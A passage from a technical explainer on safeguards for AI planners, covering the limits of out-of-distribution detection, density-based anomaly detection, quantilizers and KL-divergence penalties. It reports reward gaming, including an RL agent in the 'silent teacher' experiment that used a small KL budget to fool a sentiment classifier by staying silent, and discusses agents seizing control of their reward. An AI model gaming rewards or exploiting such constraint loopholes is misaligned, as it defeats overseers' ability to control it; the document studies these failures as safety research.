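Each minimum (strictly, greatest lower bound) is taken over the detectors in *H*. On the right-hand side, different detectors may minimize false alarms and misses, but on the left a single detector has to do both. The condition therefore holds only if doing well on familiar plans never requires doing worse on unfamiliar ones.

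### Two overlapping curves

Suppose a detector receives one number for each plan, such as the peak force of the robot's arm in suitable units. The number follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centered at 0 for familiar plans and at 2 for unfamiliar ones.

A detector that flags nothing has no false alarms, and one that flags everything has no misses, so the right-hand side of the condition is zero. But no threshold separates the curves. If half the plans are unfamiliar, the best threshold is 1, and the detector misclassifies 16 percent of the plans of each kind. The left-hand side is therefore 0.16, and the condition fails.

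More training data can't fix this. If one plan in ten is unfamiliar, the best threshold rises to about 2.1 and the error rate is 7 percent. If nine in ten are unfamiliar, the best threshold is about −0.1. An algorithm can't use the training examples to tell these cases apart, because the examples all come from the first curve in both. If it settles on a threshold of 1, its error rate in the first case is 16 percent, about nine points higher than necessary, and a million more familiar plans wouldn't lower it. Real developers face a harder problem because they don't know where the second curve is.

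Fang and colleagues prove more generally that detection is not learnable if the set of possible pairs includes one whose distributions overlap and *H* can achieve zero false alarms and zero misses, though not necessarily with the same detector. When the set includes every possible pair, learning fails for any *H* whose detectors differ at all in what they flag. Fang and colleagues also prove a similar result for AUROC, so the difficulty is not only in choosing a threshold.

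Some of this pessimism doesn't apply to a plan grader. If a familiar source and an unfamiliar source produce exactly the same plan, its grade is equally right or wrong in either case, so nobody needs to know where the plan came from. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) similarly argue in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that it makes little sense to guess the source of an input that both distributions could have produced. But overlap is a real problem when the detector measures only a summary of the plan, such as peak force, and misses a difference that affects the grade. For example, two plans with the same peak force may differ in whether there is a vase in the way.

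### When detection becomes learnable

Detection can be unlearnable even when the two distributions have no inputs in common. Fang and colleagues show this for the set of all such pairs, if *H* has a finite VC dimension, some detector in *H* passes infinitely many inputs, and every input is flagged by at least one detector. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the detectors in *H* can divide into passed and flagged in every possible way. A finite VC dimension normally guarantees success in ordinary learning from labelled examples, and most neural networks have one.

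They do find several situations in which detection is learnable:

- The distributions don't overlap, the number of possible inputs is finite, and *H* contains nearly every way of dividing those inputs into passed and flagged.
- Only finitely many distributions of familiar inputs are possible, and for each of them *H* contains a detector that is nearly the best on it and also on every *D*_out that might accompany it. If the inputs are bounded, this condition is both necessary and sufficient.
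- An equal mixture of the two distributions has a density that stays between fixed positive limits over a region of finite size, some detector in *H* makes no errors on each pair, and *H* is not too rich.
- Every unfamiliar input lies more than some fixed distance from every familiar one. They call this far-OOD detection, and under mild further conditions a detector that simply measures the distance to the nearest training examples will learn it.

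These are all assumptions about how unfamiliar inputs relate to familiar ones, and developers who have only familiar inputs can't check them. Fang and colleagues conclude that no single detection algorithm should be expected to work everywhere. They leave open the theory of near-OOD detection, where unfamiliar inputs are similar to familiar ones.

Garov and Chaudhuri consider how many examples a detector needs. Detection is uniformly learnable if developers can calculate in advance a number of examples that is enough for every pair in the set. It is non-uniformly learnable if the algorithm always stops with a good detector after finitely many examples, but nobody can bound that number in advance.

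Their no-free-lunch theorem shows how little a set of examples can reveal without further assumptions. Imagine 3,000 possible plans, of which 2,000 are familiar and equally probable and 1,000 are unfamiliar, with the division made at random. The developers collect 1,000 examples. Even if no example repeats, 2,000 plans remain unseen, half of them familiar, and nothing in the data distinguishes the two halves. A detector that flags all unseen plans raises a false alarm on half of the familiar ones, for an error rate of (1 − α)/2. A detector that passes them all misses every unfamiliar plan, for an error rate of α. No algorithm can guarantee less than

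min{α, (1 − α)/2}.

The same argument applies to developers with a million examples in a world of 3 million plans. The theorem therefore covers any set of pairs that includes such worlds at every size. When fewer than a third of the plans are unfamiliar, the floor is α, which a detector that never flags anything achieves.

In a second result, familiar plans are spread evenly over an interval, such as the distances between 0 and 1 meter that an arm might reach, except for a strip a fraction of a millimeter wide that contains none of them. The unfamiliar plans lie in that strip. Any finite set of examples has many small gaps, so the algorithm can't identify which one is the strip. If it passes plans in the gaps, it may pass an unfamiliar one, and if it flags them, it flags most of the interval. Garov and Chaudhuri use a construction of this kind to prove that, however many examples it is given,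 no algorithm can guarantee an expected error rate below α(1 − α), where α is the fraction of plans that are unfamiliar. If one plan in ten is unfamiliar, that bound is 9 percent, compared with 10 percent for never flagging. The result also disproves a more optimistic conjecture by Fang et al.

With stronger assumptions the picture improves, as this summary of their results shows.

| Assumption | Learnable without a limit set in advance? | Learnable with a limit set in advance? |
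|---|---|---|
| No overlap | Not in general | Not in general |
| A gap of more than τ between familiar and unfamiliar, with τ known | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum width |
| No overlap, and one of the two densities is smooth to a known degree | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum width |
| No overlap, and the familiar region is convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its points) | Not in two or more dimensions | Not in two or more dimensions |
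| The same, and the familiar distribution has a density | Yes | No, even with a known maximum width |

The detector for the second row passes a plan only if it lies within τ of a training example. Every unfamiliar plan is farther than τ from every familiar one, so the detector never passes an unfamiliar plan, even when a planning agent searches through 10 million candidates. The smoothness assumption in the third row gives weaker protection. A smooth density must taper off before it reaches the other distribution's support, so errors near the boundary are improbable, but they may still exist, and a search for high grades could end up there.

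The price of the balls is the number of examples. The proof divides the familiar region into small cells and asks for enough examples to reach every cell that matters. With *n* measurements per plan and a maximum width *R*, there may be up to

(2√*n* · *R*/τ)ⁿ

cells. If *R* is ten times τ, this comes to 800 cells for two measurements and about 10¹⁸ for ten. The formula is an upper bound, and real plans may well cluster in a small part of the region, in which case far fewer examples would do. But nobody gets the guarantee without knowing τ. For the coffee robot, moving the vase by a centimeter can turn a harmless reach into a breakage, so any measure of distance that consists of positions on the counter would have a very small τ.

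### Why low probability is a poor test

Flagging plans that have a low probability density can fail even when the density is estimated perfectly. This old method tries to avoid the problems above by training a generative model on familiar plans, so that it can estimate the density at any input. The method is appealing because unusual plans seem improbable almost by definition.

A density detector can fail because the densest point of a distribution may be a place where samples never occur. For example, a plan might have 1,000 independent measurements, each following a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The density is highest where every measurement is exactly 0. But a sample's squared distance from that center is the sum of 1,000 squares that average 1 each, so a typical sample lies about √1000 ≈ 31.6 from the center, and nearly all samples lie between 29 and 34. The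 density at the center is about *e*⁵⁰⁰, or 10²¹⁷, times as high as at a typical sample. The detector would therefore give its best possible score to a plan in which all 1,000 measurements are exactly average, even though such a plan would be extraordinary and in practice would probably mean that a sensor had failed.

Researchers have therefore proposed testing for typicality instead. The detector compares the log density of an input with the average log density of the distribution and flags the input if the two differ by more than some tolerance ε. With *N* inputs the test is

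|*H*(*p*) + (1/*N*) · Σ log *p*(*xᵢ*)| ≤ ε,

where *H*(*p*) is the entropy, which is minus the average log density. In the Gaussian case this passes only inputs about 31.6 from the center, so it correctly flags the all-average plan. But it looks at nothing except the density. A plan with one measurement at 31.6 and the other 999 at zero has the same density as a typical sample and passes, even though one of its measurements is more than 31 standard deviations from normal.

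Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) first drew wide attention to the failures of density detectors with *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*. They trained the generative model Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, then gave it pictures of house numbers from another collection, SVHN. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a more likely image. New CIFAR-10 photographs scored 3.464, and the house numbers scored 2.389. Each picture has 3,072 dimensions, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per picture in favor of the house numbers. A detector that flagged images with low likelihood would therefore mostly flag CIFAR-10 photographs instead of house numbers.

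A model trained on pictures of clothing also gave handwritten digits a higher likelihood than clothing, and the same effect appeared in two other kinds of generative model. A model trained on house numbers, however, gave the photographs a lower likelihood than house numbers, so the effect did not occur in reverse.

People disagree about the cause of these failures. Lily Zhang and co-authors argued in 2021 that small errors in the fitted density are enough to explain them, and that it is implausible for the relevant OOD inputs to lie where the true density is high. If they are right, better models might solve the problem. In *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models*, Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021) found that some repairs, which train a network on artificially altered images, are less robust than they first looked and fail on certain OOD datasets. They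 propose a likelihood-ratio score that doesn't need such images.

### Changing the coordinates

In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2020) make the more basic objection that density depends on the units used to describe an input, and those units are often chosen arbitrarily.

An arm has to move one meter. One engineer records the duration *t* of the movement, and another records its average speed, *v* = 1/*t*. Each number determines the other, so the two records contain the same information. Suppose the density of durations is 0.20 per second at 2 seconds and 0.02 per second at 10 seconds. By the change-of-variables rule, the density of speeds is the density of durations divided by |*dv*/*dt*| = 1/*t*², or equivalently multiplied by *t*².

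| Movement | Density by duration | Density by speed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds (0.5 m/s) | 0.20 | 0.8 |
| 10 seconds (0.1 m/s) | 0.02 | 2.0 |

Although both detectors have a perfect model of the same movements, the first engineer's rates the slow movement as one-tenth as normal as the fast one, while the second engineer's rates it as two and a half times as normal.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that, for any continuous score that stays above some positive number, a reversible change of coordinates can make the density at every input equal that score. The change only has to stretch or squeeze a single coordinate. A change of coordinates can also turn almost any distribution into a uniform one, where every input has the same density and neither the density test nor the typicality test can flag anything. Requiring a standard distribution doesn't solve the problem, because in two or more dimensions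 a change of coordinates can swap the densities of one normal and one abnormal input while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (2022) gives another worked example in which a density search fails after a change of variables.

People rarely pick coordinates in order to fool a detector. But cameras, file formats and preprocessing all transform the input for reasons unrelated to finding anomalies, so there is no particular reason to expect the default coordinates to be the right ones.

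A more promising method divides an input's density under the familiar distribution by its density under a background distribution, which describes what unfamiliar inputs are likely to look like. A change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. However, someone has to choose the background distribution. For plans, an obvious candidate is random sequences of actions. Against that background, a reach across the counter that breaks a vase looks very familiar, because it is a smooth and purposeful movement. The ratio is an improvement because it makes the assumption about unfamiliar plans explicit, but it is reliable only if that assumption is right.

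### Nearly every long plan is new

A plan that is a list of actions has no coordinates to stretch, so it has an ordinary probability, which reversible relabelling does not change. But the choice of categories creates a similar problem. Le Lan and Dinh mention how text is divided into tokens and even which language is used. If people express one plan in ten equally common wordings, each wording has a tenth of the plan's probability, so the plan looks rarer than an equally common plan with a single standard wording.

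The number of possible lists is also a problem, as it was earlier. With 50 familiar actions and 20 steps, there are 50²⁰, or about 10³⁴, possible plans. This number is finite, so the first learnability condition above can hold, but that doesn't help in practice. If any plan outside the training set might be unfamiliar, a detector can avoid missing unfamiliar plans only by passing exactly the plans it has already seen, and after a billion examples it would still flag almost every possible plan.

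Most of those sequences are nonsense, so the count overstates the number of sensible plans. Even with only three sensible actions at each step, though, there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, plans, and a million examples cover at most 0.03 percent of them. A detector therefore has to judge a plan by its similarity to the training examples, so the features chosen in advance to measure similarity can determine which plans it flags.

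For example, a simple detector might flag any plan containing a run of *k* consecutive actions that never occurred in training. Suppose the training set contains a million plans, with each action chosen at random from 50 possible actions. If new plans are generated the same way, every flag is a false alarm.

| Length of run, *k* | Possible runs | Average occurrences of each in training | New plans flagged |
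|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 400,000 | about 0% |
| 2 | 2,500 | 7,600 | about 0% |
| 3 | 125,000 | 144 | about 0% |
| 4 | 6.25 million | 2.7 | about 69% |
| 5 | 312.5 million | 0.05 | about 100% |
| 20 (the whole plan) | about 10³⁴ | about 10⁻²⁸ | about 100% |

With runs of three, the detector passes every plan, including any harmful one made of ordinary pieces, and with runs of five it flags every plan. Real plans are less random than these, so the change from passing to flagging would be more gradual, but a designer would still have to decide how much context counts as part of an action, which the training set can't determine.

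The same plan can also be familiar under one description and new under another. A hospital delivery robot has taken bleach and ammonia cleaner to various cupboards hundreds of times each. Today's plan is to take a bottle of ammonia cleaner to the third-floor cupboard, which already holds an open container of bleach. The plan is familiar if the features are the item, the route and the destination, but new if they include everything that will be in the cupboard afterwards. The difference matters because the two chemicals give off a toxic gas when they mix.

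More features aren't always better, for the same reason that the coffee robot's detector should ignore the newspaper. If the description lists the full contents of every cupboard, a delivery of paper towels will also count as new when it is placed next to a brand of soap that has never been beside paper towels before. Someone who knows some chemistry can pick the right features, but learned features may leave out the difference, as they did with dogs and cats.

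### What the theorems leave open

The impossibility theorems are worst-case results. An algorithm fails if it does badly on even one pair of distributions in the set, and that pair may be very contrived, like the interval with a tiny strip removed. Garov and Chaudhuri point out that no opponent chooses the test data when researchers evaluate detectors, and they suspect that theorems about average cases would be more encouraging. This may partly explain why detectors often work better in practice than the theory suggests.

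This is less reassuring for an agent that searches for high grades, because the optimizer's curse pushes it towards the cases where its grader is most wrong. Still, the worst case over distributions differs from the worst case over plans. The theorems allow the whole unfamiliar distribution to be as unfavorable as possible, while a search can only pick the worst plan in the world as it is. If that world has a wide gap between familiar and harmful plans, a stronger search doesn't narrow the gap.

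A planner might also have information that the basic theory excludes, because it usually has thousands of candidate plans at once. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that a batch of unlabelled inputs could help, for example by revealing α. In the example of the two curves, if half of the candidates are unfamiliar, the average force across all the candidates is 1 instead of 0. The developers then know that something has changed, but not yet which candidates are unfamiliar.

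The theorems leave room to protect a grader, mainly because they address a harder task. In the theorems, a detector errs whenever it fails to recognize that a plan came from outside the training distribution, even if the grader would have scored that plan correctly. Garov and Chaudhuri make a related suggestion for classifiers, that the loss function could account for how hard each unfamiliar input is to classify.

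What the developers know about grades determines how much easier the narrower task is. In a very favorable case, they know the exact grades of the training plans and know that the correct grade is a weighted sum of *n* measurements, but they don't know the weights. The detector can then check whether every set of weights that fits the training data gives the new plan the same grade. This happens exactly when the new plan's measurements are a linear combination of the training plans' measurements. If *n* training plans have linearly independent measurements, they determine the grade of every possible plan, so ten measurements require only ten such examples, compared with the 10¹⁸ cells.

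The coffee robot's candidate graders are weighted sums of this kind. A plan for far better coffee than the robot has ever made is far from the training data, but the graders all give it the same grade, so the detector lets it through. They give different grades to a plan that breaks a vase, so the detector flags it. A safeguard should do both, but this one works only because someone included vases in the list of measurements and was right that grades are weighted sums. If the excellent coffee is also scalding, and people's liking for it drops sharply above a certain temperature, the graders will all give the plan the same wrong grade.

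## Theorems on keeping plans close to a trusted distribution

A safeguard can draw plans from a source that people trust, such as a model of what people would do in the agent's place. Researchers call this source the base distribution. The safeguard limits how much more often the agent may choose any plan than the base distribution would, so it doesn't have to judge whether each plan is familiar.

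Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent of this kind, the quantilizer. MIRI's announcement of her work, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market but whose objective doesn't penalize causing a crash. Most people who trade stocks don't crash the market, so an agent that stays close to what they do probably won't either.

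### Quantilizers and their bound

A *q*-quantilizer ranks the plans in the base distribution by grade and picks at random from the top fraction *q*. With *q* = 0.01 and a base distribution of human plans, it picks a random plan from the best-graded 1 percent of what people would do.

Let *B*(*p*) be the probability of plan *p* under the base distribution and *Q*(*p*) its probability under the quantilizer. The top fraction has a total probability of *q*, so picking from it multiplies the probability of each plan inside it by 1/*q* and lowers the rest to zero. (A plan on the boundary gets a smaller multiple.) For every plan, then,

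*Q*(*p*) ≤ *B*(*p*)/*q*.

Now let *c*(*p*) ≥ 0 be some harm that the grader ignores. Multiplying both sides by *c*(*p*) and adding up over all plans gives

expected harm under *Q* ≤ (1/*q*) · expected harm under *B*.

If the average harm of human plans is 0.001 and *q* is 0.01, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 0.1. This bound holds even if nobody knows what the harm is or can recognize a plan that causes it.

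An agent that draws 100 plans from the base distribution and takes the best one obeys the same bound, because it can only choose a plan it has drawn. Using a smaller *q* is therefore like searching through more plans. In the earlier count, where 1 plan in 10,000 fooled the grader, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 would pick such a plan at most 1 percent of the time, even without a detector. However, its plans would be only about as good as the best of 100 human attempts.

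Taylor also proved that no other strategy has a better guarantee if all one knows is that harm is never negative and averages at most *k* under the base distribution. In the worst case, all the harm comes from the plan whose probability the agent increases by the largest factor over the base distribution, so the expected harm is *k* times that factor. If the factor can be at most 1/*q*, the agent gets the highest average grade by increasing the probabilities of the best-graded plans by the full factor of 1/*q*, as a quantilizer does.

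The same reasoning counts against always acting on the highest-graded plan that passes a distance check. If a million familiar plans are equally likely and the agent always picks the same one, the ratio is a million, and an average harm of 0.001 could become 1,000, because a familiar plan can still be the one bad plan in a million. The protection therefore depends on choosing at random among many good plans.

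The guarantee also needs a base distribution whose average harm is small. *When to use quantilization* offers an intuition for why it might be: a teacher may forget to mention some failures, but shouldn't forget mistakes they often make themselves.

### When the bound fails

*How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines what happens if the designers also left some benefits out of the grade. Large hidden benefits can then cancel large hidden harms in the base average. Suppose 99 percent of human plans have a hidden benefit of 10.1, and the other 1 percent do 1,000 units of hidden harm. The average harm is 0.01 × 1,000 − 0.99 × 10.1 = 0.001, as before. But if the harmful plans get the highest grades, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 picks only those plans, and its expected harm is 1,000 instead of 0.1.

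When no plan has a hidden benefit above *c*, the bound becomes

*k*/*q* + *c* · (1 − *q*)/*q*,

which in the example is 0.1 + 999.9, or exactly 1,000. If hidden benefits and harms are both unlimited, Carey shows that only pure imitation of the base distribution has any guarantee.

Carey also tried quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed objectives. One rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, another rewarded a car for being far to the right when it was supposed to reach a finish line, and the third let a pinball player score by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the flaw in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better on each. The quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 clearly outdid plain imitation with the hopping robot, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks. Pinball was the only task for which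 the theorem gave a guarantee. However, the theorem assumes an exact quantilizer, and Carey had to approximate one by training networks on recorded games. The top 1 percent of the 380 pinball recordings provided only about four games to learn from.

### Which base distribution to use

Critics of designs that search for the highest grade have asked what the base distribution should be and how anyone would set the cut-off. If the base distribution is uniform over all possible plans, they doubt that any *q* exists for which most of the selected plans would produce a lot of real diamonds. The objection is fair, because if only one random sequence of actions in 10¹⁵ does anything useful, *q* has to be about 10⁻¹⁵, and the bound then allows 10¹⁵ times the average harm.

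The trusted distribution could be an imitator of human behavior, or at least a distribution over plans whose outcomes people can evaluate. If people succeed at some task half the time and the grader can recognize success, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.25 succeeds nearly every time, and any harmful side effect becomes at most four times as likely. This works well for tasks that people sometimes succeed at. But if only one human plan in a billion would lead to a much better solar cell, a quantilizer that reliably finds such plans needs a *q* of about one in a billion, which makes the guarantee almost worthless.

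Another critic considers quantilizers a failure because a *q*-quantilizer is, for practical purposes, a perfect optimizer whose strategy must fit in log₂(1/*q*) bits, which is 2 bits for *q* = 0.25 and about 6.6 bits for *q* = 0.01. How much an optimizer can do with so few bits depends on the base distribution. A modest number of bits might be enough to specify a dangerous program if the distribution consists of random computer programs, but if it consists of human behavior, they only steer the agent among things that people do. Both sides seem to agree that a quantilizer is only as safe as its base distribution.

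Human behavior may not be a safe enough base distribution, since some people might plan to build an AI system with no limit on its search. If such plans get high grades, a quantilizer will make them up to 1/*q* times as likely. A narrow base distribution, such as what people type into one particular program, reduces this risk but also limits what the agent can do.

### Setting *q* from the grader's measured error

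If developers choose *q* by trial and error, they may be tempted to lower it whenever they want better results. One proposal derives *q* from the grader's accuracy on the base distribution. This seems like an improvement because developers can measure average accuracy on ordinary plans, but not on the strange plans that a search might find.

In the simplest version, due to Taylor, the developers know that the grade *G*(*p*) differs from the true value *T*(*p*) by at most *k* on average over the base distribution. The size of an error is never negative, so the quantilizer bound applies to it, and the average error under the quantilizer is at most *k*/*q*. Therefore

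average true value ≥ average grade of the top fraction *q* − *k*/*q*.

The developers choose the *q* that makes the right-hand side largest. If grades are spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the base distribution, the top fraction *q* has an average grade of 1 − *q*/2, and the best choice is *q* = √(2*k*).

| Average error of the grader, *k* | Best *q* | Guaranteed average value | Guarantee for plain imitation |
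|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| 0.0002 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.4998 |

A grader with an average error of 0.02 is accurate enough to justify picking from the top fifth of human plans (*q* = 0.2). For the top 1% (*q* = 0.01), the upper bound on the same grader's error is 2, which guarantees nothing because the scale only runs from 0 to 1.

With these numbers, a strong search requires a lot of checking. If true values and grades lie between 0 and 1, and the grader makes no error on 5,000 randomly chosen plans, the developers can be 95 percent confident that its average error is below about 0.0006. The best *q* is then 0.035, which is roughly equivalent to picking the best of 29 plans. To search as hard as picking the best of 10 million plans while keeping the possible error below 0.1, they would need about 300 million checks without an error.

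The fuller version of the proposal replaces the single grade with a probability density φ over a plan's possible values. The error is −log φ(*T*(*p*)), which is larger when the true value *T*(*p*) is less probable under φ. If this error averages at most *b* over the base distribution, its average under the quantilizer is at most (*b* + *C*)/*q* − *C*, where *C* is a constant large enough that −log φ + *C* is never negative. The agent then chooses the distribution over plans with the best worst case across all assignments of true values that satisfy this bound. Often the result is a quantilizer. Sometimes it also leaves out the highest-graded plans because their values are too uncertain.

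This is useful only if the grader is uncertain about the plans that warrant it. According to the proposal, there is reason for optimism because uncertainty can be much simpler than human values. The grader could become more uncertain the further a predicted outcome is from those in the training data, a rule that would be easy to learn and would carry over to new situations.

But the rule "be less certain further away" is simple only once someone has defined distance, which brings back the problem of choosing features that capture the vase and not the newspaper.

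The quantilizer's bound requires only sampling from the base distribution, not a distance measure, and a change of coordinates doesn't change the ratio *Q*(*p*)/*B*(*p*). So the guarantee holds even if the distance measure is poor, as long as the developers measured the grader's average error on plans and situations like those it now has to judge. If they measured it only on counters without vases, the guarantee doesn't cover a counter with a vase.

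### Plans with many steps

An agent usually has to react to events, so it can't pick a whole plan in advance. It can quantilize each step separately, but then the increases in risk can multiply across steps. Suppose a plan has 20 steps and the agent picks each from the top tenth of what a person would do next. A harmful choice can become ten times as likely at each step, so the probability of a whole sequence can increase by a factor of 10²⁰. A disaster that would happen once in a billion billion human plans could become certain, even though no single step looks unusual.

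The guarantee is much stronger if the harm from each step doesn't depend on the other steps. The bound then applies to each step separately, so the total expected harm is at most ten times that of the human plans. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* uses an assumption of this kind to extend quantilization to sequential decisions. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a standard model of an agent that moves between states as it acts.) The paper also gives an algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, so quantilizing is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization in this setting. But harms often depend on combinations of steps, as with the bleach and the ammonia cleaner.

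The proposal that derives *q* from the grader's error offers another solution. The agent first defines the original quantilizer's distribution over complete plans, then samples the first action from it, the second action given the first, and so on. Suppose *q* is 0.1 and people start with action X 90 percent of the time and with Y 10 percent of the time. Suppose also that 5 percent of the plans that start with X are in the top tenth overall, as are 55 percent of those that start with Y. The agent should then start with X with probability 0.9 × 0.05/0.1 = 0.45 and with Y with probability 0.55. If it chooses each later action in the same way, its complete plans follow the original quantilizer exactly, and the factor stays at 10 instead of growing to 10²⁰.

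To do this, the agent has to know the 5 percent and the 55 percent, which summarize every way the plan could continue. One objection is that such exact factorizations are rare, so the original problem comes back in another form. If each of 20 steps is too likely by up to 10 percent, the whole sequence is too likely by at most a factor of 6.7, which may be tolerable. If each step is too likely by a factor of 2, the total error can reach a factor of about a million.

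The proposal's defender agreed that the final distribution might be hard to factorize, but hoped to prove that some approximations have little effect on *q*. If that failed, the agent could generate plans from an approximate distribution and randomly reject some to correct the proportions. The defender gave no proof for either idea. *Quantilization*, a short reference article, describes quantilizers as more of a theoretical tool than a design to build, and a comment in Forethought's newsletter says that how to train one is an open problem.

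### KL penalties

Developers of language models have long used a related method that is much easier to train. They start with a base model that imitates human text, then train it to get high rewards while penalizing it for departing from the base model. The penalty is the KL divergence,

KL(*A*‖*B*) = Σ *A*(*p*) · log(*A*(*p*)/*B*(*p*)),

where *A* is the agent's distribution and *B* the base distribution. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

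Suppose the agent maximizes its average reward minus λ times this divergence. A short calculation with a Lagrange multiplier, given in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026), shows that the best distribution is

*A*(*p*) ∝ *B*(*p*) · exp(*R*(*p*)/λ),

where *R*(*p*) is the reward. With λ = 1, a plan that gets 9 becomes 2.7 times as likely relative to one that gets 8. Trouble starts when the grader makes a very large error. If ordinary plans get 9 and one plan in a million wrongly gets 1,000, the exponential factor is so large that the agent chooses practically nothing but the bad plan. Raising λ to 100 lowers the bad plan's share to about 2 percent, but then an honest plan that is a whole point better than another becomes only 1 percent more likely relative to it.

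The KL penalty depends on the logarithm of the probability ratio, so it grows slowly as the agent makes a rare event more likely. If an event has a base probability of one in a million, making it certain requires a divergence of only ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8 nats. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 has a divergence of at most ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, and can raise the event's probability to at most 1 in 10,000. An agent constrained only by a KL limit of 4.6 nats can raise it to about 38 percent. The limit restricts the average log ratio, so the agent can behave normally most of the time and still make one rare event far more likely.

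KL divergence has one clear advantage, which Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. If an outcome is impossible under the base distribution, it stays impossible for any agent at a finite KL divergence from it. They show that total variation distance, another common measure, does much worse, because an agent with a limit on that distance gains most by moving probability onto reward-maximizing actions, including ones that the base distribution never takes. The advantage of KL divergence depends on the base distribution giving bad actions zero probability, which a learned imitator of people rarely does.

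### What a learned imitator cannot rule out

Training an imitator *I* on the behavior of humans *H* makes KL(*H*‖*I*) small, and the penalty keeps KL(*A*‖*I*) small for the agent *A*. KL(*A*‖*H*) can still be large, because KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality. Suppose the humans never press a certain button, and the imitator matches them except that it presses the button with probability 0.001. Then KL(*H*‖*I*) is about 0.001. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has KL(*A*‖*I*) = 0, but KL(*A*‖*H*) is infinite because the agent sometimes does something the humans never do.

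More training data would lower the 0.001 for a button that people have had many chances to press. Cohen and his co-authors are more worried about situations that have never come up. They study an idealized imitator that starts with every computable hypothesis about how the humans behave and gives each a prior weight of 2 to the minus *L*, where *L* is the length in bits of the program that describes the hypothesis. The imitator updates these weights by Bayes' rule as it observes the humans' actions.

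For any hypothesis about the humans, there is a second one that makes the same predictions until some event *E* happens and then predicts that the humans will do whatever maximizes the agent's reward. As long as *E* has never happened, both hypotheses fit the data equally well, so the data can't change their relative weights. If the second hypothesis's program is Δ bits longer than the first's, the imitator gives it at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first. An agent that waits for *E* and then maximizes reward therefore departs from the imitator by at most about Δ bits over its whole life.

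In the theorem, Δ is the sum of the lengths of the shortest programs that compute the reward function, the event *E* and a number related to the target reward, plus a small constant. Δ doesn't depend on how long the agent acts or how much human data the imitator has seen. If Δ is 100 bits, or 69 nats, an agent with a lifetime budget of 69 nats could do almost anything after *E*, even if no human would behave that way.

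For the coffee robot, "if there is a vase on the counter, smash it" is a short rule of this kind. A careful imitator can assign it a low probability but can't rule it out. When a vase first appears, an agent whose reward favors smashing it can exploit that small probability.

More data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that have never occurred. Cohen and colleagues prove that, as data accumulates, the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The safe KL limit grows just as slowly.

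The theorem's importance depends partly on the paper's assumption that near-maximal reward is harmful, because a capable agent could get the most reward by taking control of the process that issues it. The idealized imitator is also impossible to compute. A real neural network might rule out vase smashing because of something it learned in other situations, or might give vase smashing more probability than the ideal imitator would.

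### The silent teacher

To see whether real models have the same weakness, the researchers trained an agent to write a teacher's lines in a conversation. Mixtral, an open language model, wrote the student's lines and was also the teacher's base model. The agent got a reward between 0 and 1 based on how positive an automatic classifier rated the student's replies. The researchers built the agent so that its total divergence from Mixtral could not exceed a fixed limit of 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

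With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. When the teacher is silent, Mixtral tends to make the student silent too, and the classifier gives an empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. The agent used much of its budget on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so continuing used very little of the budget. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit more replies, and therefore more rewards, into the conversation. With 10 nats, it managed to follow the same strategy only part of the time.

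GPT-3.5, another language model, compared the transcripts and chose those of the untrained base model over those of the 20-nat agent 89 percent of the time and over those of the 10-nat agent 85 percent of the time.

With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can make an event certain even if its base probability is only about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and his co-authors think it implausible that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps responding to a student's friendly remarks with silence. They conclude that the agent probably departed from human behavior by more than its budget, which was measured only relative to Mixtral. They did not measure how often teachers behave this way in real conversations, so the conclusion rests on their judgement.

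They also found that a longer conversation with the same total budget did not weaken the effect. Silence was about as frequent as in the shorter conversation with a budget of 10 nats, and more frequent with 20, even though the average divergence per token (a word or piece of a word) was lower. A limit per token can therefore be misleading. A seemingly tiny limit of 0.02 nats per token gives a plan of 1,000 tokens a total budget of 20 nats.

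The experiment is good evidence that an agent can use a small budget to push an imitator into a simple pattern that the imitator then continues by itself. It is weaker evidence for the rest of the theory, as the researchers acknowledge. Silence is simple for reasons that have little to do with maximizing reward, and neither Mixtral nor the trained agent was capable enough for the experiment to test what happens when an agent can seize control of its reward.

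Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic imitator as the base distribution. It keeps a set of the most plausible hypotheses about the humans and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those hypotheses assigns to it.

| Action | First hypothesis | Second hypothesis | Third hypothesis | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smash the vase | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Reach around it | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
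| Wait | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

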